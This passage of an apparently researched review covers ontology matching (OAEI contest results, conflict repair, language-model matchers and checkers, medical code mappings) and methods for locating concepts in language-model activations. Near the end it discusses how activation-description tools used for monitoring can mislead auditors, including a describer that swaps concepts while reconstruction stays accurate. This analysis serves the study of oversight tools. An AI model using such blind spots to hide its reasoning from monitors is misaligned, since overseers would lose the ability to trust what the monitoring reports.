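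Rovai used a greedy method and stricter name rules on the anatomy task. The system raised the minimum name similarity from 0.70 to 0.75 and took 15% off the score of any pair that had only its names in common. The numbers of correct links below are calculated from the reported precision.

| Stage | Links | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 12,557 | 0.102 | 0.846 | 0.182 | about 1,280 |
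| Stricter rules only | 1,590 | 0.711 | 0.746 | 0.728 | about 1,130 |
| Stricter rules and one-to-one matching | 1,154 | 0.963 | 0.733 | 0.832 | about 1,110 |

The stricter rules alone raised F1 from 0.182 to 0.728, and adding one-to-one matching raised it to 0.832. This suggests that one-to-one matching accounts for only part of the rise, although Rovai credits it with all of the improvement. One-to-one matching was still very selective, since only about 20 of the roughly 440 links it removed were correct.

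One-to-one matching works for mouse and human anatomy because most body parts in one species have a single counterpart in the other. It works badly when one ontology is more detailed than the other. If a company logs burns and fractures separately and the law has only the category "harm to health", one-to-one matching will leave at least one of the two injuries unmatched.

### Repairing logical conflicts

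Links that each look plausible can contradict the ontologies when combined. Suppose that in one ontology every *A* is a *B*, and in the other nothing can be both a *C* and a *D*. If a matcher equates *A* with *C* and *B* with *D*, any *A* would have to be both a *C* and a *D*. *A* could then have no members, and logicians call such a concept unsatisfiable.

*LogMap family participation in the OAEI 2017* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Cuenca Grau and Cross, 2017) describes how LogMap finds such conflicts. It converts the hierarchies, the exclusions and the proposed links into if-then rules, such as "if *A*, then *B*" and "if *C* and *D*, then contradiction". For each concept, it assumes that a member exists and applies every rule whose conditions hold until it reaches a contradiction or runs out of new conclusions. It tracks the links involved so that it can delete enough of them to remove the contradiction.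 LogMap uses the first repair it finds. The smallest possible repair takes much longer to compute, and there may be several of that size.

Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues list two further principles. Links should connect concepts with similar neighbours and should not change the hierarchy within either ontology. The second principle matters especially for a legal list, because an alignment that violates it can make one legal category a subtype of another when the statute keeps them separate. LogMap's standard version does not enforce the second principle, but a variant does.

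A consistent alignment can still be wrong. In the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative's *OAEI-2012 Campaign*, two tools repaired the same set of links between FMA and SNOMED. Both left no concept unsatisfiable, but LogMap deleted 2,640 links and Alcomo deleted 829. Repair can delete links that experts consider right. For a later version of this task, He and colleagues kept 6,026 reference links and set aside another 2,982 that would have caused contradictions. Wrong links can also survive repair, because a link causes a contradiction only if it breaks a rule in one of the ontologies, and many ontologies do not record which concepts exclude each other.

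### Agents that use language models

Agent-OM gives much of this work to a language model that can call other programs. To find a match for cmt's *ProgramCommitteeChair* in another conference ontology, it compares three things: the name, an explanation of the name that the model writes, and a description of the concept's place in the hierarchy. Each comparison produces a ranking *r*, and Agent-OM scores a candidate *d* by

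score(*d*) = Σ 1 / *r*(*d*),

so first place adds 1, second place ½ and third place ⅓. Qiang, Wang and Taylor, in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*, prefer ranks to average similarities because one missing description can ruin a concept's average.

In this case, *Chair_PC* came first in one ranking and *Member_PC* in another, and both scored 1. Agent-OM then used the language model to check whether each was equivalent to *ProgramCommitteeChair*, and only *Chair_PC* passed. Finally, the system searched in the opposite direction, from *Chair_PC*, and kept the link because that search led back to *ProgramCommitteeChair*.

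A link's rank doesn't measure how likely the link is to be right. Agent-OM can report only that its confidence is at least 0.90, and it leaves the exact value out of its results. The contest's evaluation software then fills in 1.0, so anyone who reads the file later will see complete certainty, even though nobody calculated that value.

Qiang and colleagues also ask the language model only about equivalence. They acknowledge that their system has no way to decide whether one of two very similar concepts is equal to, broader than or narrower than the other. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first looks for an equal concept and, if it finds none, moves up the target hierarchy one level at a time to find the closest broader one. Across four tasks, it correctly identified 75% to 98% of the equal concepts but only 17% to 51% of the broader ones. The test for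 broader concepts was strict, because the researchers removed the equal concept from the target ontology and accepted only its direct parent as the answer. Still, the large gap is consistent with earlier work by Macilenti and colleagues, cited in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), in which a method that relied on prompts alone failed on broader and narrower links.

### Two lists of incidents

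A small example shows why the relation matters. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers four kinds of harm. With shortened names, the regulator's list has five concepts:

- *Serious incident*, which includes the other four
- *Serious health harm*, including death
- *Serious property/environment harm*
- *Infrastructure disruption*, if serious and irreversible
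- *Rights infringement*, meaning a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

An invented company keeps this log:

- *Safety incident*, which includes injury and property damage
- *Injury*, meaning any harm to a person's health, from a graze to a death
- *Property damage* of any size
- *Service disruption*, meaning any interruption to a service that the company or its customers run
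- *Unlawful discrimination* under EU law

Separate teams record safety incidents and service disruptions, so no entry can be both.

After a synonym list replaces "injury" with "health harm" and "damage" with "harm", six of the 25 possible pairs share a word. The name score is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two names. The structure score is 1 if the two concepts' parents also share a word, or their children do, and 0 otherwise. The total score is 0.8 × name score + 0.2 × structure score.

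| Regulator | Company | Name | Structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious health harm | Injury | 2/3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Serious property/environment harm | Property damage | 2/4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Serious incident | Safety incident | 1/3 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Serious health harm | Property damage | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Serious property/environment harm | Injury | 1/5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Infrastructure disruption | Service disruption | 1/3 | 0 | 0.27 |

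Greedy one-to-one selection accepts the top three pairs, drops the next two because their concepts are already matched, and accepts the last. The matcher records all four accepted pairs as "equal".

These links conflict. The last link makes every service disruption an infrastructure disruption, which the regulator's hierarchy classes as a serious incident. The link between the two top concepts then makes it a safety incident, but in the log, a service disruption cannot be a safety incident. A repair that deletes the weaker link removes the one between the two disruption concepts (0.27) and leaves three links that cause no contradiction.

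Someone who read the definitions would produce a different alignment:

| Regulator | Relation | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | overlaps with | Safety incident |
| Serious health harm | is narrower than | Injury |
| Serious property/environment harm | overlaps with | Property damage |
| Infrastructure disruption | is narrower than | Service disruption |
| Rights infringement | is broader than | Unlawful discrimination |

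An evaluator who checks only which concepts the matcher paired would give it a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.75. If the relation also has to be right, all three measures are 0. This mistake could lead an employee to report every "safety incident" to the regulator, which would include grazes and leave out the permanent failure of a power grid. The repair deleted the wrong link. Deleting the link between *serious incident* and *safety incident* would have resolved the contradiction.

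The matcher never considered rights infringement and unlawful discrimination, which have no word in common. A third vocabulary that lists discrimination under breaches of fundamental rights could bridge them, and would also supply the relation. For the disruptions, a complex correspondence would be exact:

Infrastructure disruption ≡ Service disruption ⊓ ∃affects.CriticalInfrastructure ⊓ Serious ⊓ Irreversible,

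where ⊓ means "and". The company could apply it only if the log recorded what each disruption affected and whether anyone could reverse it. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as serious, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined.

A log that sorted incidents by cause would be even harder to match. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of malfunctions. Any of these could lead to any of the four harms, so all sixteen pairs of cause and harm would overlap. Even a complete and correct alignment would not help the company pick out a single reportable incident, so the company would have to record the harm separately. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database,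 a public collection, already hosts classifications both by cause and by harm, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

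## How often ontology matching is wrong

The invented matcher that compared two lists of incidents got every relation wrong. Real systems do much better than that on easy pairs of ontologies, but almost as badly on hard ones. The best evidence comes from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which runs the public matching contests. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues reported the results of the 2025 contest, in which 20 systems took part in 12 groups of tasks. The 2026 contest reuses most of these tasks, and OAEI (2026) scheduled its results for 30 September.

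### How the contest scores a system

The organisers score each system's links against a reference alignment. Experts curated the anatomy alignment by hand, while several of the medical ones come from public databases that already link disease vocabularies. Most tasks cover only links between equivalent concepts.

Some of the rules make the systems look more accurate than they would be in practice. The answers to the anatomy task are public, and the organisers have made only small changes to the task since 2007. Developers may compare their output with the answers and adjust their systems before they submit. The main reference alignment for the conference task is secret, but the organisers report each system's score at the confidence cut-off that gives the highest F1. A company that matches its own vocabularies has no reference alignment to help it find that cut-off.

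A reference alignment can also be too strict, because experts may accept links that other people would not. In the vote-based version of the conference task, voters saw only links already in the reference, according to OAEI (2025), so they could remove links but not add any. When the organisers dropped the links that fewer than half the voters supported, the ALIN system's recall rose from 0.70 to 0.81 and its precision fell from 0.66 to 0.61. These changes imply that about a fifth of the experts' links were dropped, including about half of those ALIN had missed.

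### From mouse anatomy to product catalogues

The table shows the best result on five tasks, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Task | Best system | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and human anatomy | Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| Conference ontologies in English | ALIN | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Conference ontologies in two languages | LSMatch-Multilingual | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
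| Industrial product classifications, all relations (lenient score) | MDMapper | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Complex links between conference ontologies | Matcha (only entrant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the anatomy task, Matcha proposed 1,485 links, of which about 73 were wrong, and missed about 104 of the 1,516 in the reference. But a program that accepts only identical names finds about 943 of the correct links and makes about three mistakes (F1 0.766). OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) explains that people had harmonised the two ontologies by hand, which left many trivial matches. Matcha found 82% of the links between terms with different names. LogMapLt, a simplified version of LogMap, found only 29% of those, though it found 73% of all the links.

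The conference task combines seven ontologies into 21 pairs. Matching identical names gives an F1 of 0.53, and the best system, ALIN, reaches 0.65. 38% of ALIN's links are wrong, and it misses 32% of the correct ones. Some links also change what the original ontologies imply. In one pair, links from five of the seven systems implied that every invited speaker is the author of a paper. OAEI counted 111 such changes across ALIN's alignments, though it cautions that some may be true statements that the original ontologies left out.

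In another group of tasks, the organisers translated the conference ontologies into 12 languages and matched, for example, a Czech version of one with a German version of another. The concepts stay the same, yet LogMap's F1 falls from 0.64 in English to 0.18. Most of the few links it proposes are still right (precision 0.87), but it finds only 10% of the correct ones. LSMatch-Multilingual, which has the best F1, finds 30%.

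A good result on one task also doesn't reliably predict a good result on another, even within medicine. Agent-OM, the agent system that uses a language model, came second on the anatomy task with an F1 of 0.92. When matching two tumour vocabularies, it scored 0.211, while the best system scored 0.782.

The product classifications are hard to match for a different reason. Manufacturers and retailers sort goods with several catalogues, which divide the same products differently. The reference alignment between two of them, GPC and UNSPSC, contains 17,738 overlaps and only 255 pairs of equal classes. A system that found every equal pair and nothing else would find 1.3% of the links. The organisers' lenient score gives partial credit by replacing each link with the set of narrower classes it covers, then measuring how far the proposed and correct sets overlap. Even on this score, the best average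 over five pairs of catalogues was under 13%. In the easiest pair, 64% of the reference links join equal classes, and MDMapper scored about 40%. Developers have mostly concentrated on equal concepts, and 2025 was the first year of this task. The low scores therefore reflect how existing matchers perform on vocabularies that divide a subject differently, and a system designed for such vocabularies might do better.

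Complex links, such as the one between "accepted paper" and "paper with a decision of acceptance", produced the worst result. Matcha was the only entrant on the conference ontologies, and none of its complex links was correct, partly because it combined classes and properties in a way that the contest's format does not allow. For other complex tasks, the organisers tried more lenient scores, which measure how much editing it would take to turn a proposed expression into the correct one. On one pair of conference ontologies, Matcha scored 0.591 when they compared the expressions as graphs and 0 when they compared them as trees. Because the scores can differ this much, it is difficult to tell how close any system is to producing a usable complex link.

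### Matching without labels

One task uses 50,435 unlabelled records from pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect people's response to drugs. Each record connects a drug, a genetic factor and an effect. For example, one record links codeine and a particular version of the gene CYP2D6 to a lack of the drug's expected effect. Because the records have no labels, a matcher has to use the drug, genetic factor and effect to recognise when two records are the same.

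No system registered for this task in 2025, so the organisers ran several existing ones. LogMap found no links between the unlabelled records. When the organisers added labels, every version of LogMap found links. They then changed the drugs, genes and effects connected to the labelled records, and LogMap's output stayed the same. They concluded that LogMap appears to rely only on labels and ignore the surrounding structure. Matcha matched unlabelled records in trials with only two at a time, but it ran out of memory on the full tasks. Structure can therefore replace names to some extent, although no system showed this at a realistic scale. This task is the contest's most relevant one for anyone who wants to match concepts to the unnamed numbers inside an AI model.

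### What a confidence score is worth

Users often rely on confidence scores to decide which links to accept without checking, but links with high scores can be wrong. On the contest's task about the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials), Matcha gave its links scores between 0.6 and 1, and every link with the highest score was false. However, no correct link scored below 0.93, so discarding everything below 0.9 removed only false links, reducing their number from 222 to 46. The organisers needed the reference alignment to discover this, though, and more than half of the remaining links were still wrong. All the systems on this task made false links because names shared a word.

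*The Science Data Lake* (Wilinski, 2026) provides a more systematic check. OpenAlex, a public index of research papers, sorts them into 4,516 topics. Wilinski linked these topics to terms in 13 scientific ontologies, mostly by comparing embeddings, and obtained 16,150 links with a similarity of at least 0.65. An annotator judged a sample of 300 links.

| Similarity | Links checked | Correct | Share correct |
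|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 100 | 13 | 13% |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Every wrong link with a similarity score above 0.85 joined concepts that were related but not equal, such as "bioelectronics" and "biosensors", which scored 0.856. High similarity was therefore good evidence that two concepts were related and much weaker evidence that they were equal.

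Wilinski recommends a cut-off of 0.85 and reports a precision of 0.67 for it, which is 101 correct links out of the 150 checked. This figure is probably too high for the full set. The top band supplied a third of those 150 links, but it contains only 85 of the 2,527 links above the cut-off. If each band counts in proportion to its real size, precision is

(85 × 1.00 + 2,442 × 0.51) / 2,527 ≈ 0.53.

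A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The reported recall of 0.89 is too high, because it leaves out correct links that the method never proposed. Anyone who samples links to check an alignment needs to correct for oversampling the safest ones, which are usually the easiest to oversample.

### A plateau, with exceptions

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues write that existing matching strategies and algorithms are reaching a plateau. On the anatomy task, they regard an F1 above 0.88 as at least equal to the best systems of 2007 to 2010. In 2025, eight of the 11 systems scored above that, four of them versions of LogMap, and the best reached 0.941. After about 15 years, the typical system matches the early leaders, and the gap between the best system and a perfect score has roughly halved.

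*Crowd-OM* (2026), which proposes that large groups of people check links, goes further and describes automatic matching as having reached its upper bound, but the contest results don't establish that. ALIN raised its F1 on the anatomy task from 0.851 to 0.912 in one year, and two new systems, TIM and DogMa, beat the previous records for matching data from fan wikis. The organisers also point out that established teams tend to work on new tasks instead of improving their results on old ones, so part of the plateau may reflect a lack of effort. Systems built on language models had not ended the plateau by 2025: Agent-OM came second on anatomy and fourth on the conference task. The models behind such systems have improved a lot since then, so those results don't show what a matcher built on the newest ones would achieve.

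### When experts check the links

Matching systems can ask an expert about doubtful links. The OAEI tests this with a simulated expert, a program that looks up each answer in the reference alignment but gives the wrong one with a fixed probability. Two systems, ALIN and LogMap, took part in 2025, and the table shows their F1 scores.

| Expert | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy |
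|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Never wrong | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

On the conference task, a perfect expert greatly improves ALIN's results, but an expert who is wrong 20% of the time makes them worse than having no expert. LogMap improves less with a perfect expert, but a poor one barely harms its results. On the anatomy task, where ALIN already does well alone, even an expert who is wrong 10% of the time makes its alignment slightly worse.

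An expert who answers 80% of questions correctly sounds useful, so the damage to ALIN may seem surprising. It happens because most of the links ALIN asks about are false. If *π* is the share of those links that are true and *e* is the expert's error rate, the share of "yes" answers that are right is

*π*(1 − *e*) / [*π*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *π*)*e*].

When the expert answered 20% of questions wrongly, ALIN asked about 535 links on the conference task. Judging by the published figures, about 65 of these were true and 470 false. At that error rate, the expert would correctly approve 52 of the true links and wrongly approve 94 of the false ones, so only 52 of the 146 "yes" answers, or about 36%, would be right. About 97% of the "no" answers would be right, because most of the links were false to begin with.

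LogMap's expert also has a low rate of correct approvals, with 48% of "yes" answers right at the same error rate. But LogMap uses the answers only to filter links it has already found, while ALIN can also use them to add new ones, so a wrong approval can do more harm in ALIN. The number of questions does not explain the difference, because LogMap asks about more links than ALIN on the anatomy task and still loses less.

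Requiring approval from two experts would help. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both would approve about 42 of ALIN's 65 true links and 19 of the 470 false ones, so about 69% of the approvals would be right. But the requirement would also exclude about a third of the true links. Real experts are likely to misjudge the same confusing pairs, which would reduce the benefit of a second opinion.

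An error rate of 20% or more is plausible for difficult material. *Ontologizing health systems data at scale* describes a project that linked concepts in hospital records to biomedical ontologies. Specialists reviewed links made by hand and judged correct 73.9% of 2,000 links for medical conditions, 70.7% of 116 links for drug ingredients, and 97.3% of 1,350 links for results of laboratory tests and other measurements. Nearly a third of the wrong condition links needed only a more specific target, so not all the errors were serious. The project measured errors in making links, but checking a link that someone else has proposed may be easier.

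### Language models as checkers

Experts are expensive, so researchers have begun to put the same questions to language models. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026) connected LogMap to several models and asked them only about LogMap's uncertain links. A typical question was whether two names meant the same thing, given their synonyms and a broader category for each. They compared 30 combinations of model and question format on nine biomedical tasks.

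The best checker, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the true links and rejected 73% of the false ones on average. With its help, LogMap's average F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.749, as precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851 and recall fell slightly. On most tasks, the result was close to that of a simulated expert who is wrong 20% of the time. Performance varied widely, however. On one task, the model accepted only 48% of the true links and lowered LogMap's F1 from 0.710 to 0.694. Other models accepted too many false links. On the anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99% of the true links but also 68% of the false ones, so its approval is very weak evidence that a link is true.

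These modest gains also depend on a large share of the checked links being true. About half of the links that LogMap submitted were true, so roughly three-quarters of Gemini 2.5 Flash's "yes" answers were right. If the model were equally accurate on ALIN's conference questions, where about 12% of the links are true, fewer than 30% of its "yes" answers would be right. A checker's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often its "yes" answers are right unless the share of true links is also known.

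Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Lushnei and colleagues tested this by giving a model the code numbers of two concepts without their names, and its answers were no better than guesses. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the reference file, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out that its training data included texts that use the two names as synonyms.

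*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026) reports a small test on harder concepts, using defence ontologies of very general categories, such as objects and events. Given a category from one ontology, a model had to choose its counterpart in another or answer that there was none. An open model, Qwen3-Coder, got 6 of 12 questions right, and a version with extra training on one of the ontologies got 7. Both succeeded on easy links but failed on a category that treats a person's whole life as something that happens, because the correct answer depends on a philosophical choice that the names do not reveal. Twelve questions are too few to rank the models, but the errors fit the same pattern as the contest results, with matching least reliable where two vocabularies categorize things differently.

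The models in both studies were small, and the best one dates from 2025. Stronger models now exist and may well make fewer mistakes, but true links would still be rare. If only 12% of links are true, a checker that accepts every true link could accept no more than about 1.5% of the false ones for 90% of its approvals to be right.

### Medical codes in real use

Hospitals and insurers depend on mappings between medical vocabularies every day. General practitioners (GPs) in the UK recorded diagnoses in a vocabulary called Read codes for years before they began moving to another, SNOMED CT, in 2018. Hospitals use ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Researchers must translate between these vocabularies to combine GP and hospital records.

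*Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* (Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues, 2022) audited the mapping of clinical codes in UK Biobank, a research database with half a million volunteers. Two curators separately mapped 1,313 randomly chosen Read codes to the American version of ICD-10 and then settled their differences. Only 60.6% of the codes had a precise equivalent, so even a perfect matcher could not have found one for the rest. Most of the others had to be mapped to a broader category, such as "other sleep disorders" for jet lag.

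The researchers then compared automatic methods with the curators' work. Official lookup tables that map Read codes directly to ICD-10 gave imprecise or incorrect results for 31% of codes. Mapping through SNOMED CT was much worse, with 65.9% imprecise or missing. When curators mapped Read codes to SNOMED CT by hand, the figure was still 48.2%, so many of these failures must have come from the second step, from SNOMED CT to ICD-10.

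SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2021) notes that the two vocabularies differ in purpose and level of detail, and that the right ICD-10-CM code depends on the rest of the patient's record. A program that looks up one code at a time does not have that context, so it may choose the wrong one.

The official Read tables also record how each pair of codes is related, for example whether the match is exact, the target is more general or someone needs to check it. NIST found that many mappings between standards lack this information, which lets users exclude less reliable matches. When Stroganov and colleagues did so, the share of imprecise results fell from 31% to 21%, but a quarter of the codes then had no translation.

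Mapped codes can also disagree with those that hospitals use for official statistics. In the Canadian province of Alberta, a commercial product converts the problems that doctors enter into ICD-10 codes. *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database (DAD)* (Sandhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the converted codes with those in the province's hospital discharge database. Across 498,834 records, the two agreed 43.4% of the time, though only the first three characters of each code had to match. Some of the disagreement may not come from the mapping, since the doctor's list of problems and the discharge record may describe different parts of the same hospital stay.

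The consequences of a wrong link depend on how often it is used, but an F1 score counts every link once, whether the concept is rare or common. In UK Biobank, hospital records showed 28 patients with a group of rare disorders in which the body cannot process certain amino acids. After automatic translation, the GP records appeared to show 21,173. The lookup table listed one of these disorders as a possible target for two Read codes for osteoarthritis, a common joint disease, so the program assigned the disorder to every patient with either code. Once the researchers removed the false links, 51 patients remained.

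## Finding an outside concept in a model's activations

An ordinary ontology matcher can't match a concept to a model's activations, because the activations have no names to compare. Researchers instead train a detector on labelled examples, break the activations into smaller parts and look for one that fits the concept, or have another model describe the activations in words.

### Directions learned from examples

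A language model computes a separate list of activations for each token (a word or word fragment), so researchers who want a probe for manipulation often average these into one list *h* for each labelled conversation. The probe turns *h* into the probability *p* = σ(*w·h* + *b*) that the conversation is manipulative, and training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖²,

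where *y* is 1 for a conversation labelled manipulative and 0 for any other. The first part grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

A probe can fit its training examples perfectly without having found the concept. Each layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produces 4,096 numbers per token. With fewer than 4,096 training examples, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always separate the examples exactly as labelled, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore report scores on examples the probe was not trained on.

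A high test score shows that someone can read the concept from the activations, but the model might never use it. Been Kim and other researchers introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test for use. They train a linear classifier to separate the activations for examples of a concept, such as striped things, from those for random examples. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, which for the probe above is *w* divided by its length. They then compute

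*S* = ∇*f*(*h*)·*v*,

where *f*(*h*) is the score that the rest of the model gives to some output, such as "zebra", and ∇*f*(*h*) lists how fast that score changes as each activation rises. If *S* is positive, a small step towards "striped" makes "zebra" more likely. The usual summary is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. A direction that mixed stripes with grassland could also get a high share, so the test depends on how well the examples isolate the concept.

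### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features, each of them a direction, out of many thousands. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe the standard design, which in its original version computes

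*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ(*h* − *b*)) and *ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*.

Each entry in the list *z* is the strength of one feature's activity, and *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of *h*. Training adjusts the matrices *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the list *b* to minimise ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ*z*ᵢ. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises total feature activity.

Suppose a model had only two activations and the SAE had three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) are 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, a total activity of 7. They are also 5 times the third direction, a total activity of 5. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is smaller for the single feature. Newer SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features or give each feature its own threshold.

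This training doesn't refer to any concepts, so somebody has to work out afterwards which feature, if any, corresponds to a given concept. The simplest method treats each feature as a detector that is positive whenever the feature is active, and picks the one with the highest F1 on labelled examples. As in ontology matching, this one-to-one matching fails when one side is more detailed than the other. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" in photographs of birds, which an SAE may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

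Their alternative builds a group of features, starting with the one that best fits the labelled examples. It then sets aside the examples that feature covers, adds the feature that best fits the rest, and repeats until F1 stops improving. The group counts as active if any of its features is active, and it consistently fitted the labels better than the best single feature. In ontology matching terms, this is a complex correspondence made with "or". It would suit a concept with several varieties, such as manipulation by guilt and manipulation by false urgency. "Striped belly" would need an "and", because "stripes or belly" also covers a bird with striped wings.

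A large sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more features to choose from, so some will match a concept well by luck. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. They also built pairs of images that differ in one attribute and checked whether the matched features responded to the change. The matched features in larger SAEs tended to fit the labels better but respond less reliably to the changes.

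A concept can also be spread over far more than two features. *AlignSAE* (2025) measures this spread as exp(−Σ*B*ₖ log *B*ₖ), where *B*ₖ is feature *k*'s share of the activity a concept causes. A concept spread evenly over four features scores 4. In an ordinary SAE, six relations from an ontology had scores ranging from hundreds to thousands.

### Descriptions in words

Other tools turn activations directly into text. One of them, the logit lens, needs no training. It takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into predictions of the next text fragment, applies it to an earlier layer and lists the fragments with the highest scores. The list has no grammar or context, so a reader has to guess what connects the fragments.

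An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. The training questions have known answers, and some are about instructions hidden in the original model's prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses prompts that contain a question and placeholders, where a program inserts the activations. The activations can come from any layer, and SAE features can be used instead. The program scales each inserted vector *h* to the magnitude of *r*, the vector already computed at the placeholder, and adds it to *r*, giving *r* + ‖*r*‖*h*/‖*h*‖.

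The natural language autoencoder, the tool from Anthropic that describes activations and then rebuilds them from the description, learns without such questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score it by

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and *h̄* is the average activation. A tool that always guessed *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Preliminary training on summaries of text gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

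The researchers also tested whether a description captures something that affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. When they made the added difference large enough, the new rhyme appeared roughly half the time.

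Descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. One named a particular royal chronicle, but the text discussed Korean historical records without mentioning it. Such errors matter to an auditor, who has to distinguish manipulation from comfort or hard bargaining when all three could share the theme of persuading a worried customer.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this distinction directly. He proved that a good rebuild cannot guarantee a true description. If the describing copy swapped "guilt" and "joy" everywhere and the rebuilding copy swapped them back, the rebuild would be just as accurate, but the description would mislead a human reader. He also gave several automatic judges a true account of a conversation along with false ones that changed one or two claims. Each judge had to rank the accounts using either a description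 of the activations or the transcript. A gain of 0% means the evidence helped no more than evidence from another conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

On Qwen2.5-7B, judges could use the activations or their descriptions to match an account to its conversation, with gains of 58% to 74%. They were much worse at telling the true account from its close rivals. On this second task, a language model judge gained 12% from the descriptions on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% from the transcript. The gain was 19% when an activation oracle's answer replaced the description, and at most 7% with the logit lens. The oracle answered one general question without access to the rival accounts, so a more specific question might have worked better.

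An auditor who has the transcript does not need a description of it, so Denamganaï also tested something the transcript does not show. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the judges had to decide whether it would have answered differently without the hint. He determined this by rerunning the model with the hint removed. A linear probe could detect the hint's role from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. These results favour a probe for a concept that can be defined and labelled in advance. Descriptions are more useful for suggesting what to look for, since a probe detects only the concept it was trained on.

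### Twenty-six trade-secret factors

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, used these methods to look for 26 legal factors in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. The factors, which legal experts had written decades earlier, are listed in CATO, a system for teaching legal argument. Each favours one side or the other in US trade-secret disputes. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed an employee, and the defendant if the plaintiff took no security measures.

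Real judgments usually involve several factors at once, so the researchers used artificial passages of two to four sentences. One language model wrote the passages, a second labelled each against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept a passage only if the labels confirmed that the intended factor was present and that any other factors followed from it. That left 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. In a human audit of 220 passages, with the labels hidden, the human and model labels matched on 217 (98.6%).

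This agreement is much higher than in the persuasion study by Jaipersaud and colleagues, partly because the human auditor saw only passages on which the models had confirmed the factor. In Hart's terms, the corpus therefore contains the core of each factor and little of its penumbra. The audit also compared human judgments with the models' labels, so it does not measure how often two lawyers would disagree.

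The probes were nearly perfect for every factor in every model, with an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 at the best of three tested layers on passages not used in training. Zhang and Ashley then ranked the features of ready-made SAEs by how well each separated passages with and without a factor, and trained small classifiers on the best feature or the best five. The table shows the average AUC over the 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

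| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

With the best layer for each factor, single features scored from 0.86 to 1.00. The hardest factor was the defendant's use of restricted materials, which scored 0.861 in the smallest model. Using five features together raised that to 0.970. These scores are compatible with the wide spread that *AlignSAE* reports, because a feature can be a good sign of a concept while carrying only a small part of the activity the concept causes.

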